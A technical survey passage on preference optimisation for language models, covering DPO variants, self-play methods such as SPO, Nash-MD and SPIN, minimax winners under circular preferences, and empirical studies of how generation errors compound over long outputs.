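$$\alpha\sum_i \log\pi(\tilde y_i\mid x_i),$$

where the $\tilde y_i$ are the reference policy's responses and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the effect. Minimising this term takes probability away from what the starting model usually writes and leaves more for other responses. If one of these turns out to be good, the policy has found something new, and if it is bad, the judge's verdict corrects the estimate. Some offline methods add the same kind of term with the opposite sign, to keep the policy near familiar responses. An offline learner has reason to be pessimistic because it can't check its guesses, while an online learner can afford optimism.

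XPO's data requirement depends on coverage by the best possible sampling distribution instead of by the starting model. In the two-response problem, this coverage value is at most 2, because a distribution that gives each response half the time covers every policy. For text, the only general upper limit is the number of possible responses, $|\mathcal{A}|^H$ for a vocabulary of size $|\mathcal{A}|$, which grows exponentially with the response length $H$. The true value may be far smaller if the available policies resemble one another, but that is hard to establish for a real model. In a preliminary experiment, XPO matched other online versions of DPO with significantly less preference data. Xie and colleagues warn that the modified loss may become harder to optimise as $\beta$ gets smaller, which is where exploration matters most.

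### When the models cannot represent the answer

The guarantees for on-policy DPO, $\chi$PO and XPO assume that the policy class contains the optimal policy. Shi and colleagues drop this assumption in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* and find that either DPO or the two-stage method can then outperform the other, even with unlimited data and exact optimisation.

If the reward model can represent the true reward but no available policy is optimal, the two-stage method learns the correct reward and then picks the available policy that does best on the penalised objective. DPO picks the policy that best predicts the recorded comparisons, including comparisons between responses that a good policy would rarely give, so its choice can be worse. If the optimal policy is available but the reward model is too limited to represent the true reward, the two-stage method optimises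 the wrong reward, while DPO can recover the optimal policy because it doesn't use a separate reward model.

Shi and colleagues construct a case where the two-stage method has an advantage with finite data, even without such a mismatch. The true reward is sparse, and a separate reward model can exploit that sparsity to learn from significantly fewer comparisons than DPO needs. Replacing DPO with a reward model and reinforcement learning therefore changes what the system can represent and how efficiently it learns, as well as where its responses come from.

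## Self-play as a source of fresh comparisons

Online DPO usually gets its judgements from a reward model, which scores each response separately. Self-play methods instead compare the policy's responses with one another, or with those of another version of the policy. Self-play had its best-known successes in games such as Go, where the rules determine the winner. With text, a judge has to pick the better response, and the judge's preferences may not be consistent with any set of scores.

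### Circular preferences and the minimax winner

A population's preferences can be circular even if no individual's are. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, imagine three groups of raters and three responses. One group prefers a to b, another prefers b to c, and the third prefers c to a. Each group is indifferent about the other pairs. If the groups are equally large and indifferent raters split evenly, a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each by two to one.

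A reward model must still rank the three responses. If 32% of raters prefer a to b and each of the other groups makes up 34%, the reward model scores b highest, and a policy that only maximises reward always answers b. If the first group grows to 35% and the others shrink to 32.5%, the policy switches entirely to a. A KL penalty makes this change smaller, because nearly equal rewards change the reference policy's probabilities by nearly equal factors.

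A minimax winner is a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. Let $\mathcal{P}(y,y')$ be 1 if the judge always prefers $y$ to $y'$, −1 if it never does, and 0 if the two are evenly matched. For two policies, $\mathcal{P}(\pi,\pi')$ is the average over their responses, and the minimax winner is

$$\pi^{*} = \arg\max_{\pi}\min_{\pi'}\mathcal{P}(\pi,\pi').$$

The minimax winner is a Nash equilibrium of a game in which two players each submit a response and the preferred one wins. With equal groups, a policy that always answers a loses to one that always answers c, and only a policy that gives each response a third of the time is never beaten more than half the time. With the unequal groups, the minimax winner moves only slightly, from 34% a, 34% b and 32% c to 32.5%, 32.5% and 35%. In the ordinary case, where one response beats all the others, the minimax winner always gives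 that response.

Swamy and colleagues use a cycle of preferences of unequal strength to prove that neither standard RLHF nor DPO is guaranteed to find the minimax winner, even with a KL penalty. In their example, a beats b 70% of the time, b always beats c, and c always beats a. The minimax winner chooses a and b with probability 5/12 each and c with probability 2/12. A reward model fitted to equal numbers of each comparison ranks b first, c second and a last, in order of total wins. Starting from a uniform reference policy, RLHF would therefore produce c more often than a at any penalty strength, whereas the minimax winner chooses a 2.5 times as often as c.

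### One round of SPO

Swamy and colleagues call their algorithm self-play preference optimisation (SPO). For a language model, it works as follows:

1. Sample several responses to a prompt from the current policy.
2. Ask the judge to compare them in pairs.
3. Use each response's win rate against the others as its reward. On the scale of $\mathcal{P}$, this is its average score, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss.
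4. Update the policy with a reinforcement learning algorithm such as PPO.
5. Repeat with new responses from the updated policy.

Suppose that response a always beats b, b always beats c and c always beats a, and that the policy produces them with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. With many samples, each response's reward approaches its average score against the policy. The theoretical version of SPO then multiplies each probability by $e^{\eta\times\text{score}}$, where $\eta$ is the step size, and rescales the probabilities so that they sum to 1. The last column uses $\eta = 1$.

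| Response | Probability | Average score | Probability after the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.5 | 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 | 0.54 |
| b | 0.3 | 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3 | 0.22 |
| c | 0.2 | 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 | 0.24 |

The probability of c grows by the largest proportion because c beats the most common response. In the next round, a's score is 0.22 − 0.24 = −0.02, so a starts to lose probability while c keeps gaining. A response's reward depends on what else the policy currently generates, so SPO can respond to a cycle that no fixed score could describe.

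### Why one player is enough

The older way to find a minimax winner is to train two policies against each other, which takes twice the memory and is often unstable. Swamy and colleagues show that one policy suffices, because preferences are antisymmetric:

$$\mathcal{P}(y,y') = -\mathcal{P}(y',y).$$

One player's gain is the other's loss, so both players face the same problem. If they start with the same policy, a given response has the same average score for either player. They therefore make the same updates, and their policies stay identical throughout training.

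The proof that SPO approaches a minimax winner uses regret. A learner's regret after $T$ rounds, $\mathrm{Reg}(T)$, is how much higher its total score would have been with the best single policy in every round, against the same opponents. Many standard algorithms keep regret growing more slowly than $T$. In self-play the learner's own score is always zero on average: in the example, 0.5 × 0.1 − 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0. The regret is then just the total score that the best fixed policy would have had against the learner's past policies. If $\bar\pi$ is the average of those policies, every policy $\pi$ satisfies

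$$\mathcal{P}(\pi,\bar\pi) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathcal{P}(\pi,\pi_t) \le \frac{\mathrm{Reg}(T)}{T}.$$

As training continues, the right-hand side goes to zero, and no policy can beat the average policy by more than a vanishing margin.

For episodes of $H$ decisions with $|\mathcal{A}|$ possible actions at each, Swamy and colleagues prove that the average policy is a minimax winner up to an error of

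$$8H\sqrt{\frac{\log|\mathcal{A}|}{T}}.$$

SPO's error bound grows linearly with the horizon, whereas Ross and Bagnell's bound for behaviour cloning grows with its square, but the two bounds measure different things. The proof for SPO assumes that the policy has a separate entry for every possible partial text, and that each entry is updated using the exact average reward that would follow each token. This applies even to partial texts that the policy almost never writes, so the analysis contains no unfamiliar situations. It shows how quickly an idealised optimisation approaches the minimax winner, but gives no bound on how a neural network trained on limited samples behaves after a mistake. The number of rounds required is also impractical, since an error of 0.1 with 100 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000 takes about 690 million rounds, and doubling the length quadruples that number.

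The guarantee also requires a judge with fixed preferences that the learner can query on any pair of responses during training. The judge may be noisy, and it may label comparisons in batches between policy updates if the batches grow more slowly than $\sqrt{T}$. Its preferences must be antisymmetric, so a language model that favours whichever response it reads first would violate this assumption unless it judged each pair in both orders. As with on-policy DPO, the policy also learns any mistakes the judge makes.

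### Experiments on simulated control

Swamy and colleagues tested SPO on a simple choice among three options and a set of simulated control tasks, but not on language models. They compared it with a learner that fitted a Bradley-Terry reward model. Both learners used the same reinforcement learning algorithm and could query the true preferences throughout training. To save computation, SPO compared each new trajectory with a queue of 10 to 1,000 recent ones.

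| Preferences | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Circular | Choose among three options, judged by three groups in varying proportions | SPO's average choices almost matched the minimax winner, while the baseline typically settled on one option |
| Circular | Move a four-legged robot on a plane, where a final position loses to those in the 45-degree slice ahead of it | SPO's final positions swept round full circles during training, as the minimax winner would suggest |
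| Based on a true reward | Control tasks where the trajectory with more reward wins | SPO matched or beat the baseline |
| Based on a true reward, with random errors | The same tasks, with some judgements reversed | SPO matched the baseline on some tasks and did noticeably worse on others |
| Dependent on the whole episode | Earn a high reward, but stay below a limit in the last quarter | SPO consistently learned to earn more before the last quarter, while the baseline often struggled |

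SPO did worse with noise because it has no reward model to average out the errors. The baseline did poorly on the last task because its reward model scored each moment separately and could not represent a limit on one part of the episode. On the tasks with a true reward and no errors, SPO also used only 1 million judgements against the baseline's 2.5 million, although neither method had been tuned to reduce that number.

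None of these experiments tests compounding error directly. Both learners trained on their own fresh trajectories, so neither had the covariate shift of an offline learner. Swamy and colleagues did not include DPO or vary the length of the episodes. The run with a frozen reward model, described earlier, comes closest, but it shows the harm from outdated judgements rather than from outdated behaviour.

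### Two benefits with different causes

SPO is robust to circular preferences, while PPO and DPO are not. Swamy and colleagues treat this property as separate from robustness to compounding errors. The two come from different parts of the algorithm, though accounts of self-play often conflate them.

Sampling from the current policy addresses covariate shift because the judge then scores or compares responses that contain the policy's own mistakes. The game formulation addresses circular preferences. It would be needed even if every response were a single word, as a, b and c in the example could be, so that an error had no later decision to affect.

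Each part can also work without the other. The minimax winner in the cycle, which gives each response a third of the time, can be calculated from recorded comparisons of all three pairs, without sampling anything. In the earlier example of the Moon and the Earth, a truthful judge's preferences aren't circular, and a good reward model would be enough to correct the policy's mistakes. So if SPO beats DPO on some task, that doesn't by itself show that DPO's errors compounded.

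Swamy and colleagues suggest that standard RLHF or DPO may find the minimax winner on average if it is repeated with frequent batches of comparisons from the latest policy. Each new reward model would approximate how well responses do against the current policy. In their three-option experiment, however, updating the reward model more often made learning unstable.

### Who plays whom

Nash learning from human feedback, introduced by Munos and colleagues, replaces the reward model with a preference model that estimates how likely a person is to prefer one response to another. In the main version, Nash-MD, the current policy plays against a blend of itself and the starting policy. Munos and colleagues argue that a preference model depends less than a reward model on the policy that generated its training data. If preferences don't fit the Bradley-Terry model, the score that a reward model fits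 to a response depends on which other responses raters compared it with, even with unlimited data. A preference model avoids this problem because it can fit each pair separately, but with limited data it must still extrapolate to responses unlike any in its training data.

*Direct Nash Optimization* (DNO, 2024) likewise aims for the Nash equilibrium of a general preference function. Swamy and colleagues describe it as using online DPO to carry out SPO's updates. A method by Wu and colleagues shares SPO's full name but is abbreviated SPPO. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) describes SPPO as having a language model play against its previous version.

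*Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) introduces SPIN, which creates comparisons without a judge. SPIN starts with a supervised fine-tuning dataset of prompts and reference responses. In each round, the model from the previous round writes its own responses to the prompts, and training applies a loss like DPO's that always treats the reference response as preferred and the model's response as dispreferred. Training stops improving the model once the model's responses have the same distribution as the references.

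| Method | Who plays whom | Who judges | How fresh the data are |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPO | The current policy against its own samples | A preference function available throughout training | New responses at every update, sometimes compared with a queue of recent ones |
| Nash-MD | The current policy against a blend of itself and the starting policy | A preference model fitted beforehand | New responses at every update, but an old judge |
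| DNO | The policy against itself | People, a strong language model or a fitted preference model | New responses in every round |
| SPPO | The new policy against its previous version | Typically a language model | New responses in every round |
| SPIN | The previous version of the policy against stored reference responses | Nobody: the reference always wins | New losing responses in every round, but fixed winning ones |

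Chen and colleagues applied SPIN to a seven-billion-parameter model that had already undergone supervised fine-tuning. Using 50,000 examples from the fine-tuning dataset, they raised its average score on a set of public benchmarks from 58.14 to 63.16. More supervised fine-tuning on that dataset either did not improve performance or made it worse. But SPIN always treats the reference as the better response, which can mislead the model. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* that the model's response to some prompts may be as good as the reference or better, and SPIN would still train against it.

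The theory behind several of these methods provides little information about compounding errors. Munos et al. and Li et al. both treat a complete response as one action, so their analyses have a horizon of 1.

### The average policy and the final policy

SPO's guarantee applies to the average of all the policies during training, but developers usually release the last one. In the cycle, the update from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.54, 0.22 and 0.24 moved the policy slightly away from equal thirds, raising the KL divergence between equal thirds and the policy from 0.070 to 0.089. Further updates make the policy spiral outwards, favouring each response in turn. With small steps, the average over training can still be close to equal thirds. Similarly, the four-legged robot covered the whole circle only over the course of training.

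To use the average policy, a developer would have to store every past version and pick one at random for each response, which is impractical for large models. In practice, SPO returns the policy that does best on validation data, which the guarantee doesn't cover. The problem matters mainly when preferences are circular. If one policy clearly beats all the others, self-play moves towards it without cycling.

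Nash-MD avoids the spiral by blending the starting policy into the current one. Suppose the starting policy is uniform and has a weight of 0.2 in a geometric blend, which multiplies powers of the two policies' probabilities. With the same step size as before, one update from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 gives about 0.50, 0.24 and 0.26, and the divergence falls from 0.070 to 0.058. Munos and colleagues prove that, for a policy stored as a table of probabilities, Nash-MD's final policy converges without keeping past versions. It converges to the equilibrium of a game with a KL penalty, and this equilibrium is closer to the starting policy than the minimax winner is.

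Later work aims to make the final policy converge without this compromise. *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (2025) notes that a large class of standard algorithms does not achieve this, and gives a method whose final error after $T$ rounds shrinks as $\log d/T$, where $d$ is the number of actions. If each action is a complete response of $H$ tokens, $d = |\mathcal{A}|^H$ and $\log d = H\log|\mathcal{A}|$, so this bound also grows linearly with length. The method needs the exact average score of every action in every round, but language model training provides only noisy judgements on a few sampled responses.

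*Minimax Last-Iterate Convergence in Matrix Games with Observed Actions* (2026) studies a more realistic case, in which players see only the payoffs they receive and their opponents' actions. According to *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026), algorithms with guarantees for the final policy exist for two-player Nash learning, but there is no general guarantee for the extension to more players. Li and colleagues put SPIN, SPPO and related methods into a single framework. Their general algorithm returns the final policy, but their convergence analysis concerns the average. All these guarantees are for idealised learners, so they don't establish that self-play with a large neural network will converge.

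### When self-play is supervised fine-tuning

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* proves that a simplified form of SPIN has the same expected gradient as ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The simplified form replaces SPIN's logistic loss with a linear one and samples from the current policy at every update. For a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ of reference responses, it minimises

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right] + \mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y'\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y'\mid x)}\right],$$

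where each update treats the sampled responses $y'$ as fixed data. The reference policy doesn't depend on $\theta$, so the first term has the gradient of supervised fine-tuning. The gradient of the second is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y'\mid x)\big] = \sum_{y'}\nabla_\theta\,\pi_\theta(y'\mid x) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0,$$

because the probabilities of all responses always sum to 1.

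For example, suppose a model answers "Yes" 70% of the time and "No" 30%, with one parameter for the log-odds of "Yes". Training against a sampled "Yes" pushes the parameter down by 0.3, and training against a sampled "No" pushes it up by 0.7. On average the two cancel, since 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.3 × 0.7. The model's own samples therefore add noise to the update without changing its expected direction.

This simplified SPIN is online, on-policy and a form of self-play, yet on average it makes the same updates as behaviour cloning, so it protects no better against covariate shift. Fresh samples help only if something distinguishes the better ones from the worse. The linear form of SPIN counts every sampled response equally as a loser, whereas in SPO the judge's preferences give responses different rewards, so their updates don't cancel out.

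The theorem doesn't fully apply to SPIN as Chen and colleagues use it. They rejected the linear loss because training on a stored batch of responses could keep lowering the probability of the losing ones without limit. With their logistic loss, the equivalence still holds up to a constant factor for the first update of each round, because the policy then equals the reference policy and every pair has the same weight. After that, the pairs' weights differ and the samples no longer come from the current policy. SPIN's advantage over further supervised fine-tuning must come from these two changes or from other differences in training.

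## Measurements of how errors grow during generation

A widely repeated argument holds that language models must fail on long outputs. Yann LeCun, a computer scientist at New York University and then also at Meta, put it on a slide of a Harvard lecture, *Objective-Driven AI* (2024). Suppose that each token has a probability $e$ of taking the text outside the set of correct answers. An answer of $n$ tokens is then correct with probability

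$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n.$$

With $e = 0.01$, about 37% of 100-token answers are correct, but only about one 1,000-token answer in 23,000. LeCun concludes that models that generate one token at a time are "doomed" without a major redesign. He repeated the claim in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

The argument gives no reason to prefer online training, because a model trained online also writes one token after another. Either kind of training can only make $e$ smaller. The formula also does not describe compounding error. With a constant $e$, the expected number of errors, $en$, grows linearly, and only the share of answers without any error falls exponentially. If a flawless answer scores 1 and any other scores 0, the expected loss is $1-(1-e)^n$. With $e = 0.01$, this is 0.63 for 100 tokens and 0.87 for 200, so doubling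 the length less than doubles the loss.

### What the exponential assumes

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, lists three assumptions: the error rate is the same at every position, errors are independent, and the model never repairs them. LeCun has acknowledged that independence is a strong assumption, as Sawtell-Rickson (2025) notes in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*

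Miranda proposes an alternative in which a text is either on track or off track. At each token, a text that is on track goes off with probability $e$, and one that is off track returns with probability $r$. The probability of being on track after $n$ tokens is

$$\frac{r}{e+r} + \frac{e}{e+r}(1-e-r)^n.$$

Even a small chance of repair makes a large difference when $e = 0.01$.

| Chance of repair at each token | On track after 100 tokens | On track after 1,000 tokens |
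|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.001 | 39% | 9% |
| 0.01 | 57% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 95% | 95% |

Miranda suggests testing which formula better fits the success rates of a model paired with a program that checks its steps, such as the proof checker Lean, but reports no results.

Part of the disagreement comes from the definition of $e$. If a correct answer can include a slip and its correction, a text with a slip can still belong to LeCun's set of correct answers. His $e$ is then the rate of errors that no continuation could repair, which may be far lower than the rate of visible mistakes. Let $e_t$ be the probability of such an error at token $t$, given that none has happened before. The probability of a correct answer is then exactly the product of the terms $1-e_t$, even if errors are not independent. How quickly this probability falls with length depends on whether $e_t$ falls, stays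 constant or rises as the text gets longer, which has to be measured.

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue that most of the risk of error comes from a few key tokens. They cite a measurement that about 9% of tokens in natural text depend strongly on distant context, and expect the error rate on the other tokens to approach zero as context accumulates. In that case, an answer with $k$ key tokens, each with error rate $e_{\text{key}}$, is correct with probability close to $(1-e_{\text{key}})^k$.

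If key tokens make up a fixed share of the answer, the chance that it is correct still falls exponentially with length. With 9% key tokens and $e_{\text{key}} = 0.01$, a 1,000-token answer is correct 40% of the time and a 10,000-token answer about 0.01% of the time. The decay is slower than exponential only if the number of key tokens, $k$, grows more slowly than the length. For example, if $k$ is the square root of the length, the 1,000-token answer is correct about 72% of the time and the 10,000-token answer about 37%. Arbuzov and colleagues propose this slower growth as a hypothesis and acknowledge that they have not fitted their formula to data.

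A commenter in *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, accepts that a model's text can leave the training distribution but disputes that it must then become incoherent or false. For example, a model may be able to correct a wrong sentence about Sydney even if that sentence was not in its training data.

*The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) distinguishes errors that accumulate during generation from failures of learning, though both can spoil a long answer. A model's own mistakes may prevent it from carrying out a plan, or training may never have taught it to plan.

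### Success rates on longer tasks

Success rates on tasks of different lengths provide a rough test of how the risk of failure changes. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures these rates for agents, which are language models that use tools to carry out tasks. It defines a task's length as the time a person needs to complete it. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which its predicted success rate is 50%.

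Toby Ord found in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that METR's data fit well with a constant risk of failure for each minute a task would take a human. A constant risk implies that an agent's 80% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, is about a third of its 50% horizon. METR reported a smaller ratio, between a sixth and a quarter, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025).

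Later analyses used a more flexible curve for the success rate at length $t$, the Weibull curve

$$S(t) = \exp\!\big(-(t/s)^{\kappa}\big),$$

where $s$ sets the scale. The risk of failure per minute is constant if $\kappa = 1$, rises with length if $\kappa$ is larger and falls if it is smaller. METR's ratios correspond to a $\kappa$ between about 0.63 and 0.82. According to *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), an analysis by Hamilton found values of 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for humans, and Ord has concluded that the risk probably isn't constant.

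This looks like the opposite of compounding, since the risk seems to fall as a task goes on. But Ord points out that for agents with the same 50% horizon, a lower $\kappa$ means a shorter 99% horizon, the task length at which an agent succeeds 99% of the time. The 99% horizon is about 1/69 of the 50% horizon when the risk is constant, and about 1/420 when $\kappa = 0.7$.

The curves also compare different tasks, so they can't show how the risk changes within a single task, as *Within-task hazards of AI agents* explains. Suppose an agent has a constant failure rate of 1 per hour on half of all tasks and 0.1 per hour on the rest. Overall, 36% of runs fail in the first hour, 25% of the remaining runs fail in the second, and 17% of those left fail in the third. The risk appears to fall because a growing share of the surviving runs are on the easier tasks. The same mixing could hide a risk that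 rises within every task. Repeated runs of the same tasks can separate the effect of mixing from changes in risk within each task.

Agents' transcripts provide some direct evidence that models can recover from errors. METR compared 31 failed runs by a GPT-4 agent with 32 by a later model and found that the later model adapted to its mistakes much more often. The GPT-4 agent tended to repeat actions that had already failed. The models differ in many ways, so the comparison doesn't show what kind of training produced the improvement.

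*A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) asks models to repeat one simple operation, which removes much of the variation between tasks and most of the need for planning or knowledge. Each position in the output has a single correct answer. The probability of an entirely correct output fell more steeply than an exponential, typically after 10 to 300 items, far too few for the model to have run out of context. The study describes this with a formula borrowed from physics, in which an error at one position makes errors at other positions more likely. Without that coupling, the formula gives ordinary exponential decay.

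This looks more like compounding than METR's results do, but a steep decline does not prove that mistakes cause further mistakes. If the error rate rose by 0.0001 with every item, perhaps because the model gradually loses count, and earlier errors had no influence, the probability of a perfect output would be 60% for 100 items and 13% for 200. A constant error rate of 0.005 would give 61% and 37%. To distinguish the effect of earlier errors from increasing difficulty, one would have to change the earlier answers and see whether later accuracy changes.

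### Exposure bias

In teacher forcing, a language model trains on correct prefixes, the beginnings of human-written texts. During generation, it continues prefixes it wrote itself. This covariate shift is called exposure bias.

*Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) measures the resulting accumulation of error. Let $\varepsilon$ be the model's average divergence per token from the correct distribution on human-written prefixes, and let $R(\ell)$ be its total divergence over $\ell$ tokens when it continues from its own text. If its own prefixes caused no additional trouble, $R(\ell)$ would be about $\ell\varepsilon$. The excess accumulated error, as a percentage, is

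$$100\times\frac{R(\ell)-\ell\varepsilon}{\ell\varepsilon}.$$

For example, if $\varepsilon = 0.02$, the total error over 100 tokens should be 2. A measured total of 3 is an excess of 50%. If the excess is 50% at every length, the total still grows linearly, but at a higher rate, so errors compound only if the percentage excess rises with length.

The study reports that errors accumulate and that perplexity, the standard measure of how well a model predicts text, does not capture this. A quantity closely related to perplexity had a correlation of 0.9997 with average error per step, but only 0.40 with length-adjusted error on the model's own text. A developer who monitors only perplexity could therefore overlook the problem.

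Comparing errors on the two kinds of prefix tests for covariate shift much more directly than plotting success against length. The main difficulty is that nobody knows the correct distribution after an odd sentence the model wrote itself, so in practice researchers have to use another model's distribution instead. The study also suggests that accumulated error is one reason GPT-2, a language model from 2019, became repetitive and incoherent in longer texts. But this happened when the software searched for highly probable text, which can favour repetition even without accumulated error. Results from GPT-2 are also weak evidence of how often today's models recover from errors.

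More recent papers often assume that errors compound. The position paper *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (Shen, Qin and colleagues, 2026) claims that a model trained by teacher forcing never learns to recover from failure. "Never" is probably too strong, because human writing contains corrections, retractions and arguments about false claims. Arbuzov and colleagues describe self-correction in the middle of an answer as routine for modern models, but many of these models have also trained on their own outputs, so their corrections don't show that imitation alone is enough to teach self-correction.

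### Drift in a simulated market

*Adversarial Post-Training of Foundation Models for High-Frequency Trading* (Bismuth, Mohl and colleagues, 2026) measures how error changes with position in the sequence and compares several kinds of further training. Its model, which has 78.5 million parameters, reads 500 real messages placing or cancelling orders for Google's shares and generates the next 500. Each message is 26 tokens long. A simulated exchange processes each generated message, and the updated list of open orders affects what comes next.

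Bismuth and colleagues compared the distributions of real and generated tokens at each position across 4,096 held-out periods. They measured the difference as KL divergence divided by the entropy of the real tokens, so that easy and hard positions would be comparable. This divergence was 3.1 times as high in the last 25 messages as in the first 25. It did not rise this way when they compared real data with other real data.

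They then trained the model on whole sequences. A second network, the critic, learned to distinguish real from generated continuations, and the model learned to produce continuations that the critic would classify as real. Both kept training as new continuations arrived. This reduced the growth in divergence from a factor of 3.1 to 2.3. The table shows how much divergence each version added after its first 25 messages, compared with the starting model.

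| Further training | Change in added divergence | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence-level training with the critic | −26% | −33% to −20% |
| More likelihood training with the same computing budget | +3.9% | −6% to +14% |
| Random parameter changes of similar size, with the best version selected | +27% | +15% to +37% |

More training on the original objective therefore didn't slow the drift, while a small amount of sequence-level training did. The critic training used fewer than 50 million tokens, compared with about 48 billion in the original training.

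The rise in divergence still does not show that the starting model predicts worse after its own messages. Suppose a model of a share price predicts each change one cent too high, whether the preceding prices are real or generated. Its error per step never changes, but its generated price is one dollar too high after 100 steps and five dollars after 500. The deviation summed over all steps grows with the square of the length because each error stays in the price, even though unfamiliar situations cause none of the growth. Detecting covariate shift would require comparing the model's next-step errors after real and generated histories, as the measure of excess accumulated error does.

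Some of the drift may nevertheless compound. Bismuth and colleagues suggest this for the spread, the gap between the best buying and selling prices. A simulated spread that is slightly too wide changes which orders can trade immediately, which changes later messages and can widen the spread further. Training with the critic made the spread 34% less realistic, although overall realism improved by about 17%. The critic read the messages but not the list of open orders, which determines the spread.

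The experiment also cannot separate the effect of fresh data from that of sequence-level feedback, because training with the critic introduced both. A run with the same kind of critic on a stored set of old continuations would help distinguish them.

A lower growth rate can also be misleading. When Bismuth and colleagues replaced their optimiser with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that scores several continuations of the same context against one another, the divergence grew even more slowly. But it started 75% higher than the original model's, and after 500 messages it was only 1.0% lower, compared with 11.3% lower with their own optimiser.

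### Removing past mistakes

The most direct way to test whether earlier mistakes cause later ones is to remove the earlier mistakes. *Retrieving from Your Own Mistakes* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) did this with a retriever, a model that searches a collection of texts for passages that help answer a question. Each question needs two to four passages. At every step, the retriever reads the question and the passages it has already found, then picks another. Ordinary training uses histories that contain only correct passages, but in use any wrong passage stays in the history for all later steps.

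On questions needing four passages, 70% of the histories at the third step and 89% at the fourth already contained a wrong passage. In a fixed set of 3,403 situations, the ordinary retriever found a missing passage 67% of the time when its history contained no wrong passages and 20.8% of the time when it did.

When Qiu and colleagues deleted the wrong passages from the same histories, the success rate rose only from 20.8% to 32.1%. The mistakes therefore accounted for about 11 points of the 46-point difference, or roughly a quarter. Most of the rest probably reflects harder questions, on which the retriever was more likely to fail both early and late. A simple correlation between early and late errors would have greatly exaggerated the effect of compounding.

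Qiu and colleagues then changed the training histories using a version of DAgger. At the start of every epoch (pass through the data), they ran the retriever on the training questions and took half of the training examples from the histories it produced. The list of needed passages supplied a correct next choice even after a mistake. The next table gives the percentage of cases in which each retriever found a missing passage on the same fixed set of histories.

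| Wrong passages in the history | Trained on correct histories only | Half from visited histories, collected once | Half from visited histories, refreshed every epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.0 | 67.2 | 69.0 |
| One | 25.0 | 32.2 | 35.8 |
| Two or more | 14.5 | 25.1 | 29.2 |

The refreshed retriever improved most in the later steps, as covariate shift predicts. During ordinary use, its advantage was one or two points in the first two steps, 11 points in the third and 8 in the fourth. Deleting the wrong passages helped it by only 2.2 points, so it had also become much less sensitive to its own mistakes.

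Much of this gain was available offline, without fresh histories. The ordinary retriever found every needed passage within its top five results for 44.6% of questions. This rose to 47.9% with plausible wrong passages inserted into correct histories, to 48.4% with histories collected once from an ordinary retriever, and to 50.5% with histories refreshed using the current retriever.

These comparisons used a single random seed. In the main experiment, the refreshed version averaged 49.3% over five seeds, so its real advantage over histories collected once may be smaller than 2.1 points. The evidence for refreshing is stronger on two sets of longer questions, where the retriever had to find three to eight passages. Refreshing raised the share of questions with every needed passage in the top ten from 22.7% to 28.0% on one set and from 28.3% to 34.7% on the other.

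This is good evidence that a model's own errors can cause further errors and that suitable training can reduce the effect. However, it comes from a small retriever with an exact list of correct choices, and no such list exists for writing an essay or holding a conversation.

### On-policy distillation

On-policy distillation replaces that list with a stronger language model. The student writes an answer, and the teacher gives its own probability for each token, given the student's text up to that point. This is the closest common analogue of DAgger for language models, because the student's text and the teacher's feedback on it are both newly generated. Dhakal, Jinadu and colleagues point out in *DistillLens* (2026) that in ordinary distillation the student imitates stored answers, often written by the teacher, and so never trains on its own mistakes.

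If $\pi_\theta$ is the student and $\pi_T$ the teacher, the usual objective is to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{H}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_T(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}\right],$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the student's text before token $t$. If the student gave a sampled token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.1, the log-ratio is 1.61, and training makes the token less likely. If the teacher gives it 0.8, the log-ratio is −0.47, and training makes it more likely. A reward for a complete answer is a single number, whereas this method provides feedback on every token.

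On-policy distillation can work well. *On the Position Bias of On-Policy Distillation* (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter student with a 30-billion-parameter teacher. The student's accuracy on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, rose from 21.4% to 48.0%, compared with the teacher's 62.8%. But this gain includes everything the student learned from a better model, so it doesn't isolate the benefit of training on the student's own text.

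The same study found that the teacher's feedback becomes less useful later in an answer. With a smaller student and teacher, training on only the first 30% of each answer's tokens worked about as well as training on all of them, while training on only the last 30% improved the student very little. When the teacher continued an answer the student had started, its chance of reaching the correct result fell quickly towards the student's own as the student's portion got longer.

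In the terms of the imitation theory, these answers have poor recoverability, meaning that even the teacher often can't recover after a mistake. The student may therefore gain mainly by learning to avoid early errors, and much less by learning to repair them. The results from late tokens could also be weak because the end of a solution contains fewer important decisions. The teacher's falling success rate supports the first explanation but doesn't rule out the second.

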